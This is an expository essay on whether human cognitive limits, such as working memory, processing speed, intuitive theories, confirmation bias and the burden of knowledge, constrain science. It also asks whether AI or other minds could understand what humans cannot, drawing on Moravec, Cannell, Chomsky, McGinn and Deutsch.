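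The oldest known skulls of *Homo sapiens* are roughly 300,000 years old and held brains of about modern size, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Within a few thousand years, it had begun independently in several parts of the world, including the Near East, China and Mexico. It is hard to believe that people on different continents, some with no contact, all became clever enough to farm at nearly the same time.

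Climate is a better explanation for the timing. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, pointed out that the last ice age was dry, that the air held little carbon dioxide for plants, and that the climate varied sharply over short periods. They proposed that farming was impossible until these conditions ended. *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, a more recent economics paper, links the invention of farming to seasonality and offers an explanation for why people consumed less after adopting it. If farming left people worse fed, the date they adopted it is a poor guide to when they became intelligent enough to farm.

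But climate can't be the whole explanation. *Homo sapiens* lived through an earlier warm period, between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, without taking up farming. Perhaps people were less able then, but there may also have been too few of them, or they may have accumulated too little knowledge. Shulman gives the example of Tasmania, where a small, isolated population lost some of its fishing techniques. When few people know a skill, a handful of deaths can wipe it out, so a small group may lose skills as fast as it invents them.

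If so, the threshold for civilisation depended on the climate, the number of people in contact with one another and what earlier generations had taught them, as well as on individual intelligence. Humans could have been intelligent enough for a very long time before civilisation began. Bostrom may still be right that they are not far above the minimum, because their brains changed so little in that time. But the abilities that mattered most at that stage were probably learning from others and preserving skills. A species could be barely good enough at those and still be either good or bad at physics.

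### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec's argument is more directly about reasoning. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* reproduces a passage from his book *Mind Children* (1988) in which he called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has had time to make brains very good at both. Reasoning seems hard to us because we are bad at it, and seeing seems easy because everyone does it well. This would explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often do well at tasks we find hard and badly at tasks we find easy.

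In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) roughly estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. His university, Carnegie Mellon, had desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but robots could barely find and move the pieces.

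In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, the economist Ege Erdil (2024) revised the argument. He pointed out that an ability's age alone can't be what matters, because basic communication is old and computers are far better than people at exchanging data. He proposed that evolution has heavily optimised an ability only if it is old and being better at it led to many more descendants. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while mathematics and research meet neither. He therefore predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract reasoning in science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

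Erdil also suggested identifying poorly optimised abilities by looking for a large gap between the best people and the average person with the same training. Wallace used similar reasoning about mathematicians in 1889. A large gap in achievement need not reflect a large gap in ability, which weakens both arguments.

### How far machines have passed people

Arithmetic fits Moravec's account best. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand and published 707 digits in 1873, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months, about two million times as many as Shanks got right.

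In chess the gap is smaller but still very large. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs reached the level of a human beginner by 1957, with a rating of about 800, and passed the best human players in 2006. By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, while the highest rating any person had ever reached was 2882. On the Elo scale that chess uses, the difference D between two ratings predicts the weaker player's share of the points:

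E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With D = 676, E is about 0.02, so the best human player in history could expect about two points from a hundred games. This estimate is approximate because the programs' ratings come largely from games against other programs.

These ratings show no sign of a ceiling near the level of the best human players. Programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year in the 14 years after passing it.

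How long machines take to cross the human range is a separate question. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes a dispute about whether the range is so narrow that machines will pass through it almost at once. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that going from beginner to superhuman play took more than 30 years. English draughts also took over 30 years, and AI Impacts estimates that going from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft took about twenty. Go had seemed to support the idea of a narrow range because programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion in about six months. Five months after AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, a new version that had learned only by playing itself beat the May version in 89 games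 out of 100.

Most of the difference in skill between a beginner and a champion comes from practice, so these times don't measure how much one brain differs from another. But they suggest that machines may take decades to go from beginner to expert at a task, and may then keep improving well beyond the experts.

Vision fits Moravec's account less well. Computers took more than 14 years to match untrained people at sorting photographs into categories, as one would expect if evolution had made people very good at seeing. But AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that computers then took only three years, from 2012 to 2015, to pass the better of two trained people, whose error rate was 5.1%. The human scores come from very few people, and the test isn't a pure measure of an ancient skill because some of the categories were obscure. Still, Moravec's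 account gives little reason to expect machines to overtake people so soon after catching up with them.

The slow progress of robots fits the general account but not Moravec's own timetable. He expected household robots that could cook and clean bathrooms to arrive between 2000 and 2010, and machines that reasoned like people to arrive only in the 2030s. He thought reasoning would take longer because it relied on a huge store of practical knowledge about the world. As Erdil notes, fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots.

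In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox properly. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks that fit the paradox. He also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill, since it may depend on the older abilities that Moravec considered hard to copy.

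Narayanan suggests that feedback may explain the pattern better, since nothing scores a million legal arguments as quickly and reliably as the rules of chess score a million games. Arithmetic, chess and Go fit both explanations, because they are recent in evolutionary terms and also easy to score. Driving is more informative because it depends heavily on perception and movement, and Narayanan describes self-driving cars as already much safer than human drivers, though they took more than 15 years of testing on public roads. Defenders of the evolutionary explanation could reply that nobody evolved to drive, but if they can say the same kind of thing about every counterexample, their explanation predicts very little.

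### The case that the brain is already near its limits

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain leaves little room for improvement, given its size and energy supply. He begins with the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cannell argues that useful computation needs far more energy than this because it has to be reliable. He treats each signal at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as a multiplication that needs about 100,000 charged particles to be accurate. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, each multiplication takes 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If the brain does 10¹⁴ of these a second, they need at least 0.16 watts. Cannell gives a range of 0.1 to 1 watt, and adds up to about 1 watt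 for sending signals along the brain's wiring. He estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts, and concludes that this is within about a factor of ten of the least power possible.

The idea that evolution has found a good design has some independent support. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have the same basic arrangement in the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events, although their brains look nothing alike. An arrangement shared by such different animals may be hard to improve on, at least with neurons.

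Cannell's physics has held up less well. He helped to fund a contest for technical criticism of his argument, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the main objections. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiny tiles that copy each bit from one to the next, losing energy every time. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, replied that the voltage along a short wire rises almost everywhere at once, so there is no such copying. Another winner, spxtr, calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable could carry data using about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell had given a theoretical minimum of about 10. This counts against a general physical limit, though it doesn't prove that a microscopic wire could do as well as a thick cable. The contest's organiser, who had been sympathetic to Cannell, became much more sceptical. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic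 Limits on Computation* also rejects his analysis of energy.

Even if Cannell were right, the second premise could still be true. His claim is about what a machine can do with 10 watts and a brain-sized volume, but an AI developer can use a warehouse of computers. In his footnotes, he accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers, and he excludes from his claim the methods people learn and use to discover new theories of physics.

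### A well-tested learner put to new uses

Learning provides a stronger objection to the premise than energy does. Erdil points out that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while recording the strength of every connection in a brain would take about 100 terabytes. Genes therefore can't specify what each connection does, and selection must have acted mainly on the brain's general layout and the rules by which it learns. Hundreds of millions of years of selection for learning to see, move and find food may have made those rules excellent. If people use the same rules to study chemistry, their ability to learn it would have improved as a correlated response to that selection.

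Erdil's own comparison supports this. He estimated that the leading AI systems of 2024 used at least as much computation as a brain and learned from far more data. He reasoned that if their learning methods had been as good as the brain's, they would already have been superhuman. The brain's better learning methods should be valuable in science, where a researcher may have only a dozen observations.

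Although Shanks and the chess champions also had brains that learn in this way, and practised for years, machines far surpassed them. Learning well does not give a person an exact memory or the speed to check millions of positions. The premise therefore holds for calculation and for searching possibilities under fixed rules, and very probably for keeping track of a long proof, which needs similar exactness. Evolutionary history gives much less reason to think that people fall far short at learning from a few examples or guessing a hidden cause.

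Where people fall short in scientific reasoning, a lack of selection is only part of the reason. The brain's materials, its energy supply, the need for a head small enough to be born and the length of human childhood would have limited any ability, including the ones foragers needed most. Tracking antelope may have made people natural scientists, but these limits would still have applied. The case that AI could surpass human researchers is therefore stronger than the argument from selection suggests, because it doesn't require that evolution neglected reasoning.

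## Measured limits of human scientific thinking

Skull size and a long childhood limited how the human brain could evolve, but it takes experiments to show where working scientists have difficulty. Most of the relevant experiments gave students a few seconds or minutes to solve problems with known answers, whereas a scientist has months, a computer and colleagues who point out mistakes. A limit found in the laboratory can therefore have little effect on research.

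### Keeping several things in mind

Working memory is the information that a person keeps active while thinking. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) argued for about four. People remember more on ordinary memory tests because they silently repeat the items and group them into units called chunks. For example, someone who knows 911 as an emergency number can remember its three digits as one chunk.

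The paper *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan kept people from silently repeating the words they had to remember. People recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together. Capacity varies with the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can recall about eight digits or six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes.

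Research involves relating things as well as remembering them. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many variables people can relate at once. They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, if a drug works better in women than in men, two variables interact, the drug and sex. If the difference between the sexes is larger in old people, three variables interact, and if age changes that difference only among smokers, four do.

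Halford's team showed 30 academics graphs of such interactions between made-up variables and asked them to complete sentences describing the graphs. Accuracy fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five the academics did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account, quotes participants saying things like "I kept losing information". The participants were used to reading this kind of data, which makes the result more relevant to science than most memory experiments. But the team chose unfamiliar problems so that nobody could group the variables into chunks, as experts do in their own fields.

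People can use notation to get around much of this limit. James Clerk Maxwell's 1865 theory of electromagnetism had twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside later used vectors to condense them into the four that students learn today. A vector represents three numbers with one symbol, so readers can treat them as one chunk.

Computers go further, since a statistics program can estimate a five-way interaction in less than a second. But the program needs enough data, as would a mind with unlimited working memory. Five yes-or-no variables divide patients into 2⁵ = 32 groups, so even a trial of 640 people would average only 20 per group. Someone also has to decide which combinations to test, and 20 variables contain 15,504 different sets of five.

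The limit probably does the most harm earlier, when a researcher is forming an idea about an unfamiliar system, such as a cell in which dozens of genes affect one another. Halford warned in a University of Queensland (2005) news release that overloaded workers may simplify a task in a way that leaves something out. A researcher who does this may not notice the omission.

Language models don't have this limit in the same form, because many can take in hundreds of thousands of words at once. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models at the time often missed information in the middle of a long text. Later models are much better at finding a single fact. But Halford's task required people to relate every variable to the others, and a model that can find any sentence in a long book may still fail to see how five sentences relate to one another.

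### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of how fast people process information while performing a task. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

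2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Only differences that matter to the task count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

Other tasks give similar figures. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder studied one for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, which works out at 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second. By contrast, the colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

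The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. Zheng and Meister also list 13 bits a second for listening to English, 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech. These figures differ partly because of different assumptions about how predictable language is. Even 50 bits a second would be tiny compared with what the eyes send, so it would still be unclear why people use so little of that information.

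A bigger problem with applying the figure to science is that it measures choices and captures little of the work behind them. A mathematician who thinks about a conjecture for a year and then announces that it is false has produced one bit. Zheng and Meister cite the game Twenty Questions as a sign that thought itself is this slow, because a player thinks of one of about a million things within a few seconds. But choosing an object for a game is very different from searching for a proof.

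The limit does restrict how much a scientist can read. Someone who read 300 words a minute for 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, would get through about 1.4 billion words in a 40-year career, while developers train language models on trillions. Faster connections to the brain might not help people much, since Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a brain implant may end up about as fast as making a phone call. Scientists reduce what they have to take in by using graphs, abstracts and software that picks out unusual measurements. AI needs these aids less, but people also benefit from the bottleneck if Neil Lawrence is right that it forces them to form compact theories.

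### Intuitive theories beneath scientific training

Children form their own theories of motion, heat and living things long before anyone teaches them science. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) tested whether these theories survive after people learn science. They asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements on ten topics as true or false, as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Intuition and science agree on half the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "The sun revolves around the Earth".

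The students were less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects. They were also slower, averaging about 3.8 seconds compared with 3.3 for the other statements. In most subjects, the delay remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, which suggests that students who knew the science still had to overcome the older idea. But in mechanics, the students got only 50% of the conflicting statements right, no better than guessing, so many had probably never learned the science. Parts of the answer key are also disputable. For example, it marks "Fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame consists of hot gas and soot.

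Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger study of 150 students in 2012. According to Bonar's account from their college, *science fact or fiction*, the study found the same pattern, and students with more expertise in a subject took longer over its conflicting statements, which is hard to explain as ignorance.

Professional scientists show similar effects. In *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge* (2009), Goldberg and Thompson-Schill asked people to decide quickly whether things were alive. Biology professors had more trouble with plants than with animals, as young children do, although the difference was smaller than among students. The blog Cognition and Culture describes an experiment in which expert physicists misremembered where a moving object had stopped. Their errors fitted Newton's laws less well than impetus physics, the medieval idea that a thrown object carries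 a force that gradually runs out.

Deborah Kelemen and colleagues tested a different intuition, that natural things exist for a purpose, in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2012). According to the university magazine Bostonia, they asked 80 scientists at leading American universities to judge statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". The scientists accepted fewer such statements than students did, but they accepted more when they had only 3.2 seconds to answer. In a follow-up that the British Psychological Society describes, humanities academics did no worse than the physical scientists. This suggests that education in general may suppress the intuition as effectively as scientific training does.

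Scientists have much longer than 3.2 seconds to review a paper, and Kelemen says they can curb the bias by thinking twice. Equations also help, because a physicist can calculate where a ball will land even if their intuition about it is wrong. Intuition has more influence on which explanations a scientist thinks of, especially in a new field with no established theory to correct it. These experiments don't measure that influence, so they show that old theories persist but not that those theories hold science back.

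AI models can pick up mistaken beliefs from human writing. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful because they had learned to imitate human text more closely. Developers have since greatly reduced such errors with further training. A mistaken assumption that nearly everyone shares is harder to correct, because nobody knows to train against it.

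### Looking for confirmation

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. Peter Wason reported the classic experiment in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increase. Many students guessed something narrower, such as numbers going up in twos, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12, which could not reveal the mistake because they fit both rules. Only six students reached the right answer without first announcing a wrong one.

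Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) that the students' strategy of testing cases that fit their guess is often sensible. Wason's rule was unusual because it was much broader than the obvious guesses. Someone who suspects that a rare gene causes a disease learns more from examining people who carry it than people who don't. Wason's experiment is therefore weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it first appears.

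For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described the same experimental procedure but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical views. They also agreed poorly with one another.

Some suspicion of unwelcome results is reasonable. When physicists announced in 2011 that neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light, most of their colleagues assumed an error, and the team later found a badly connected cable. But Mahoney's reviewers were judging a disputed question in psychology, where they had much less reason for confidence. His study shows that peer review, which is supposed to correct individual bias, can add its own, though it covers only one journal and one topic and so can't show how common the bias is.

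Ordinary arguments within a laboratory may do better. Kevin Dunbar observed molecular biologists at work for *How Scientists Really Reason* (1995) and found that colleagues at laboratory meetings often challenged a researcher's interpretation and proposed others. That fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people judge other people's arguments better than their own. Scientists have also invented procedures that don't depend on anyone's fairness. In a blinded trial, for example, doctors don't know which patients received the drug, so their hopes can't affect what they record.

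There is some evidence that AI models share a related bias. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. Its later ratings of him moved towards the position it had just defended, and moved further when the instructions gave it an apparent choice of which essay to write. People show both effects. Writing a political essay is very different from running an experiment, but an AI agent that has spent hours developing a hypothesis may be similarly biased when it judges the results. To counter this, its operators can give the data to a fresh copy of the agent that has never seen the hypothesis, which a human laboratory cannot do with its researchers.

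### The burden of knowledge

A scientist has to learn what is already known before adding to it. The economist Benjamin Jones argued that this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man*, represents the cost of an innovator's education as

E = (bD)^ε

Here b is the breadth of what the person learns, D is the depth of knowledge in the field, and ε is a positive number that sets how fast the cost rises. If the depth doubles, a person can learn only half the breadth at the same cost. The alternatives are to study longer or work with people who know the rest. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor conceived its architecture but needed Federico Faggin to turn it into a working chip.

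Jones looked for these responses in American patents. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century, with increases in each of 36 technological categories. Among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. He measured specialisation by how often inventors working alone switched fields between consecutive patents, and found that specialisation increased by about 6% per decade.

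The age figures are the least secure, because Jones had to take birth dates from a public website that covered only a non-random subset of inventors. Larger teams could also have other causes, such as cheaper communication. But Jones found that patents that built, directly or indirectly, on more earlier patents tended to have more inventors, as his theory predicts. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

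Jones found that the average age at first invention was about 29 in almost every category. This goes against the simplest version of the theory, in which deeper fields need more study and so people should start inventing later in them. He argues that few people would enter a field that demanded years of extra study for no extra income, so inventors in deep fields specialise more narrowly instead.

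The burden of knowledge appears to slow research more directly than the limits psychologists measure. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2005) found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their noted advances rose by six years over the twentieth century. These innovators became less productive when young and did not make up for it later. Jones offers the burden of knowledge as one reason a huge increase in the number of researchers has not made productivity grow faster.

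AI escapes most of this burden. Jones's argument depends on the fact that people can't hand over the knowledge in their heads directly, as they can physical goods. A trained model can be handed over, because each copy keeps everything the original learned.

### Institutions that fit human limits

Much of how scientists organise their work makes sense as a response to these limits. A paper is usually short enough to read in one sitting. A discipline covers roughly what a student can learn before starting research, and the head of a laboratory can closely follow the work of only a limited number of people. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes science as organised around scarce expertise, and raises the question of what would become scarce instead if AI made reasoning abundant.

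Collaboration lets people do what none of them could do alone. In 2015, two teams at the CERN particle physics laboratory published a joint paper with more than 5,000 authors measuring the Higgs boson's mass. But people have to coordinate by talking and writing, which convey at most a few dozen bits a second. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for a group of 10 and about 12.5 million for a group of 5,000. Large collaborations therefore divide the work so that most pairs of members never need to communicate, which is easier when the parts of a problem are fairly independent.

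Dividing knowledge between disciplines can also hide discoveries. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recounts how Don Swanson (1986) noticed that one set of papers linked fish oil to blood viscosity, while another linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that restricts blood flow to the fingers. He proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's, a connection no publication had made. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. Swanson formed the hypothesis entirely from existing papers that specialists in different fields had not read together. A system that has read both literatures has an advantage in finding such connections.

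AI could lose the disagreement that human institutions provide almost by accident. People trained in different places make different mistakes, so they can catch one another's. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that AI scientists built on language models risk a "cognitive monoculture", in which they think alike and miss promising directions. Human science has the same problem to some extent, since cautious funders favour safe proposals and reviewers have rejected many papers that later became famous. There is no consensus on how serious the risk is.

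In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers story ideas from an AI model. Readers judged these writers' stories to be more creative than those of unaided writers, but the stories were also more alike. A thousand copies of one model could likewise produce similar hypotheses. Developers can give the copies different instructions or use models from several companies, but models that learned from much the same text may still share blind spots.

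## Whether some science is beyond human understanding in principle

Notation, computers and colleagues help people get around many of the limits that psychologists measure, but some truths might still be out of reach for any human, however much time and help they had. That would be a limit in principle. A limit in practice applies to truths that people could grasp but would need a million years, rather than a few centuries, to discover. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) draw a similar distinction between hard and soft limits. They think that if science reaches a limit, it will probably slow down gradually, as each advance takes more resources than the last, rather than stop suddenly.

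### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. In *What kind of creatures are we*, he borrows an idea from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that the mind supplies only a limited range of "admissible hypotheses". This limit is useful because endless theories fit any set of observations, and a scientist who took them all seriously would never settle on one. But a mind that readily thinks of some hypotheses must find others difficult or impossible to reach. Chomsky believes the same is true of questions, so a different kind of mind might ask good ones that no human could formulate.

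Chomsky's favourite comparison is with a rat in a maze. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but according to *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014), no amount of training will teach them one based on prime numbers. In the version described in the blog post *Cognitive Capacity*, the rat has to turn at the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh branches, and so on. A rat might memorise the first few turns, but without the concept of a prime number it couldn't work out that the next ones come at the thirteenth and seventeenth.

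The inference from evolved minds to permanent mysteries has five steps:

1. The human mind is a biological organ with an inherited structure.
2. A structure that makes some kinds of thought possible rules out others.
3. So there are thoughts that no human can have.
4. Some of those thoughts are true theories about the world.
5. Writing, computers and colleagues could not bring those theories within human reach.

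Chomsky considers it a truism that human understanding has limits. The genes that give people arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different. The claim about bodies is hard to dispute, but the extension to minds is less certain, because a computer also has a fixed structure and yet can run an enormous variety of programs. It does have limits, but every other computer shares them. A mind's structure may therefore guarantee that it has some limits, but not that a differently built mind would escape any of them.

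The last two steps need separate evidence. We can't tell from biology whether the thoughts we can't have include any important science. Chomsky himself notes that people lack the navigational abilities of ants and bees but can sometimes match them with instruments.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, although electrons are an ordinary part of nature. McGinn argued that humans are similarly closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Looking inward reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain reveals cells and signals, and he thought no concept we formed to explain those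 would explain experience. Jerry Fodor's review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, *Too hard for our kind of mind*, summed up the diagnosis as people being either not smart enough or "smart in the wrong way".

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, replied that the monkey is a poor comparison because electrons don't puzzle it, since it cannot understand the question, let alone the answer. Language lets people pose questions that no animal can, and they understand the one about consciousness well enough to be baffled by it. Dennett wanted a clear case of a creature that could be baffled by a question but never understand the true answer. He also pointed out that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, which should include the ones that state the answer.

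McGinn suggested that we might be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. But some five-year-olds grow up to be physicists, so his example fits the ceiling in practice better than the ceiling in principle. Dennett's point about sentences is weaker, since a person can follow each sentence of a proof and still not see why the theorem is true. Chomsky makes the related point that English contains infinitely many sentences but none of them are Greek, although an English speaker can learn Greek from a textbook written in English. Dennett's reply weakens the analogy with rats, at least for questions people already ask. It can't rule out important questions that nobody can ask, and nobody could give an example of one.

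McGinn also relied heavily on how baffling consciousness seems. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that people can have a true theory and use it without grasping it intuitively. In a later paper with Edis, they give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one the way they picture a cube, but an n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners and n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges, so a tesseract has 16 corners and 32 edges.

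Physics has been in this position since Newton, who called the idea that objects could act on each other across empty space "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. Chomsky argues that scientists responded by lowering their goal from understanding the world itself to finding theories they could understand. He may be right that gravity remains a mystery in his sense, but astronomers still used Newton's theory to find Neptune. If all mysteries were like this one, they would do little to hold science back.

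### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" and holds that they can understand anything that any other being can. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch answers him in a passage of *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He replies that if brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He considers the claim that we lack something no tool could supply equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

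In *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Deutsch based the claim on two kinds of universality. The first is computational. In the 1930s, Alan Turing described a simple machine that, given enough memory and time, could carry out any procedure that any other machine of its type could. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow that machine's rules, and so can carry out any computation. The second is the ability to create explanations, which Deutsch acknowledged is much more controversial.

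Deutsch thinks people differ in kind from other animals. He told the economist Tyler Cowen (2021) about wild gorillas that learn a complicated series of hand movements for opening a difficult kind of nut. An injury that disables the thumb makes one of the movements useless, but injured gorillas still make it every time. This is decent evidence that gorillas copy the technique without knowing what each movement is for. It doesn't show that creatures who do have explanations can find every explanation there is.

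### Computing without understanding

Universal computation supports Deutsch's view less than it seems to. Suppose that an AI model with 100 billion weights discovers a new theory of physics. If the model is of a common type, it does about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce each word. Someone who did one a second by hand, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first word of the explanation. Using a computer would be faster, but the computer would then be doing the arithmetic instead of the person.

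The person might not understand the result, either. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. The answers are good, but the person has no idea what they mean. One could reply that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese. If so, the person and a huge amount of paper would together understand the new physics, but the person alone still wouldn't. A participant in the forum discussion makes the same point about small children, who can learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing why anyone would want to.

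Deutsch doesn't claim that carrying out a computation is the same as understanding it, so he needs the second kind of universality. But his argument that a barrier to human understanding would be supernatural treats a theory closed to humans as having no explanation, which follows only if humans can understand every explanation. A theory could be entirely natural, and another species could understand it, even if people never did.

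The history of science gives Deutsch better support. People whose brains evolved for foraging have worked out what stars are made of and how genes copy themselves, so the ability they used is clearly very general. But a list of successes can't show how general it is, because it would never include truths that humans are unable to think of.

Boudry and colleagues are more cautious optimists. They point out that people keep inventing new aids to thought and can combine them in endless ways. No single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but they argue that the scientific community does. They therefore want believers in permanent mysteries to show that no possible combination of aids would help. That is a lot to ask, and it becomes less reasonable once the aids include AI. If an AI model found a theory and people could only read off its predictions, it would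 be odd to say that humans understood the theory.

### Chiang's scientists

Ted Chiang's short story *The Evolution of Human Science* is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" now do the research and share it directly from brain to brain. Human scientists study translations of the metahumans' papers, take their devices apart and try to work out from a distance what their laboratories are doing. Even the most brilliant humans find the translations puzzling.

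The story is not a clear illustration of cognitive closure, because the human scientists in it can understand at least some metahuman science, though very late. Experiments have recently confirmed one scholar's interpretation of metahuman genetics papers that were ten years old. Suppose that people needed ten years to decipher each year of metahuman research. After 25 years they would have understood only the first two and a half years of it, and they would fall further behind every year. This practical limit could end human science as effectively as a limit in principle, because people would never make an original discovery in those fields, even if they could eventually understand every result.

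The story also separates three things that scientists usually try to do together: check a result, use it and understand it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Frank Nelson Cole said it took him three years of Sundays to find the factors of 2^67 − 1. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon without knowing how he found them. Computers can likewise check proofs that are far too long for a person to read.

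People can also use what they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Walker (2025) points out in *The Death Of The Scientist* that the AI system AlphaFold can predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins but doesn't explain the physics of how they fold. And people can understand a theory that is wrong, as medieval astronomers understood one that put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

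A clinical trial could show that an AI-designed drug works even if nobody knew why. It would be harder to predict whether the drug would work for patients unlike those in the trial, because people often need an explanation to know where a result will stop holding. Without one, they would have to test the drug on each new kind of patient or trust the AI.

### Limits that apply to every mind

Some questions are beyond AI as well as people. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of H's answer. If the answer is that D stops, D runs forever, and if the answer is that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. This rules out a single method that works in every case, but people and computers can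 still settle many individual cases.

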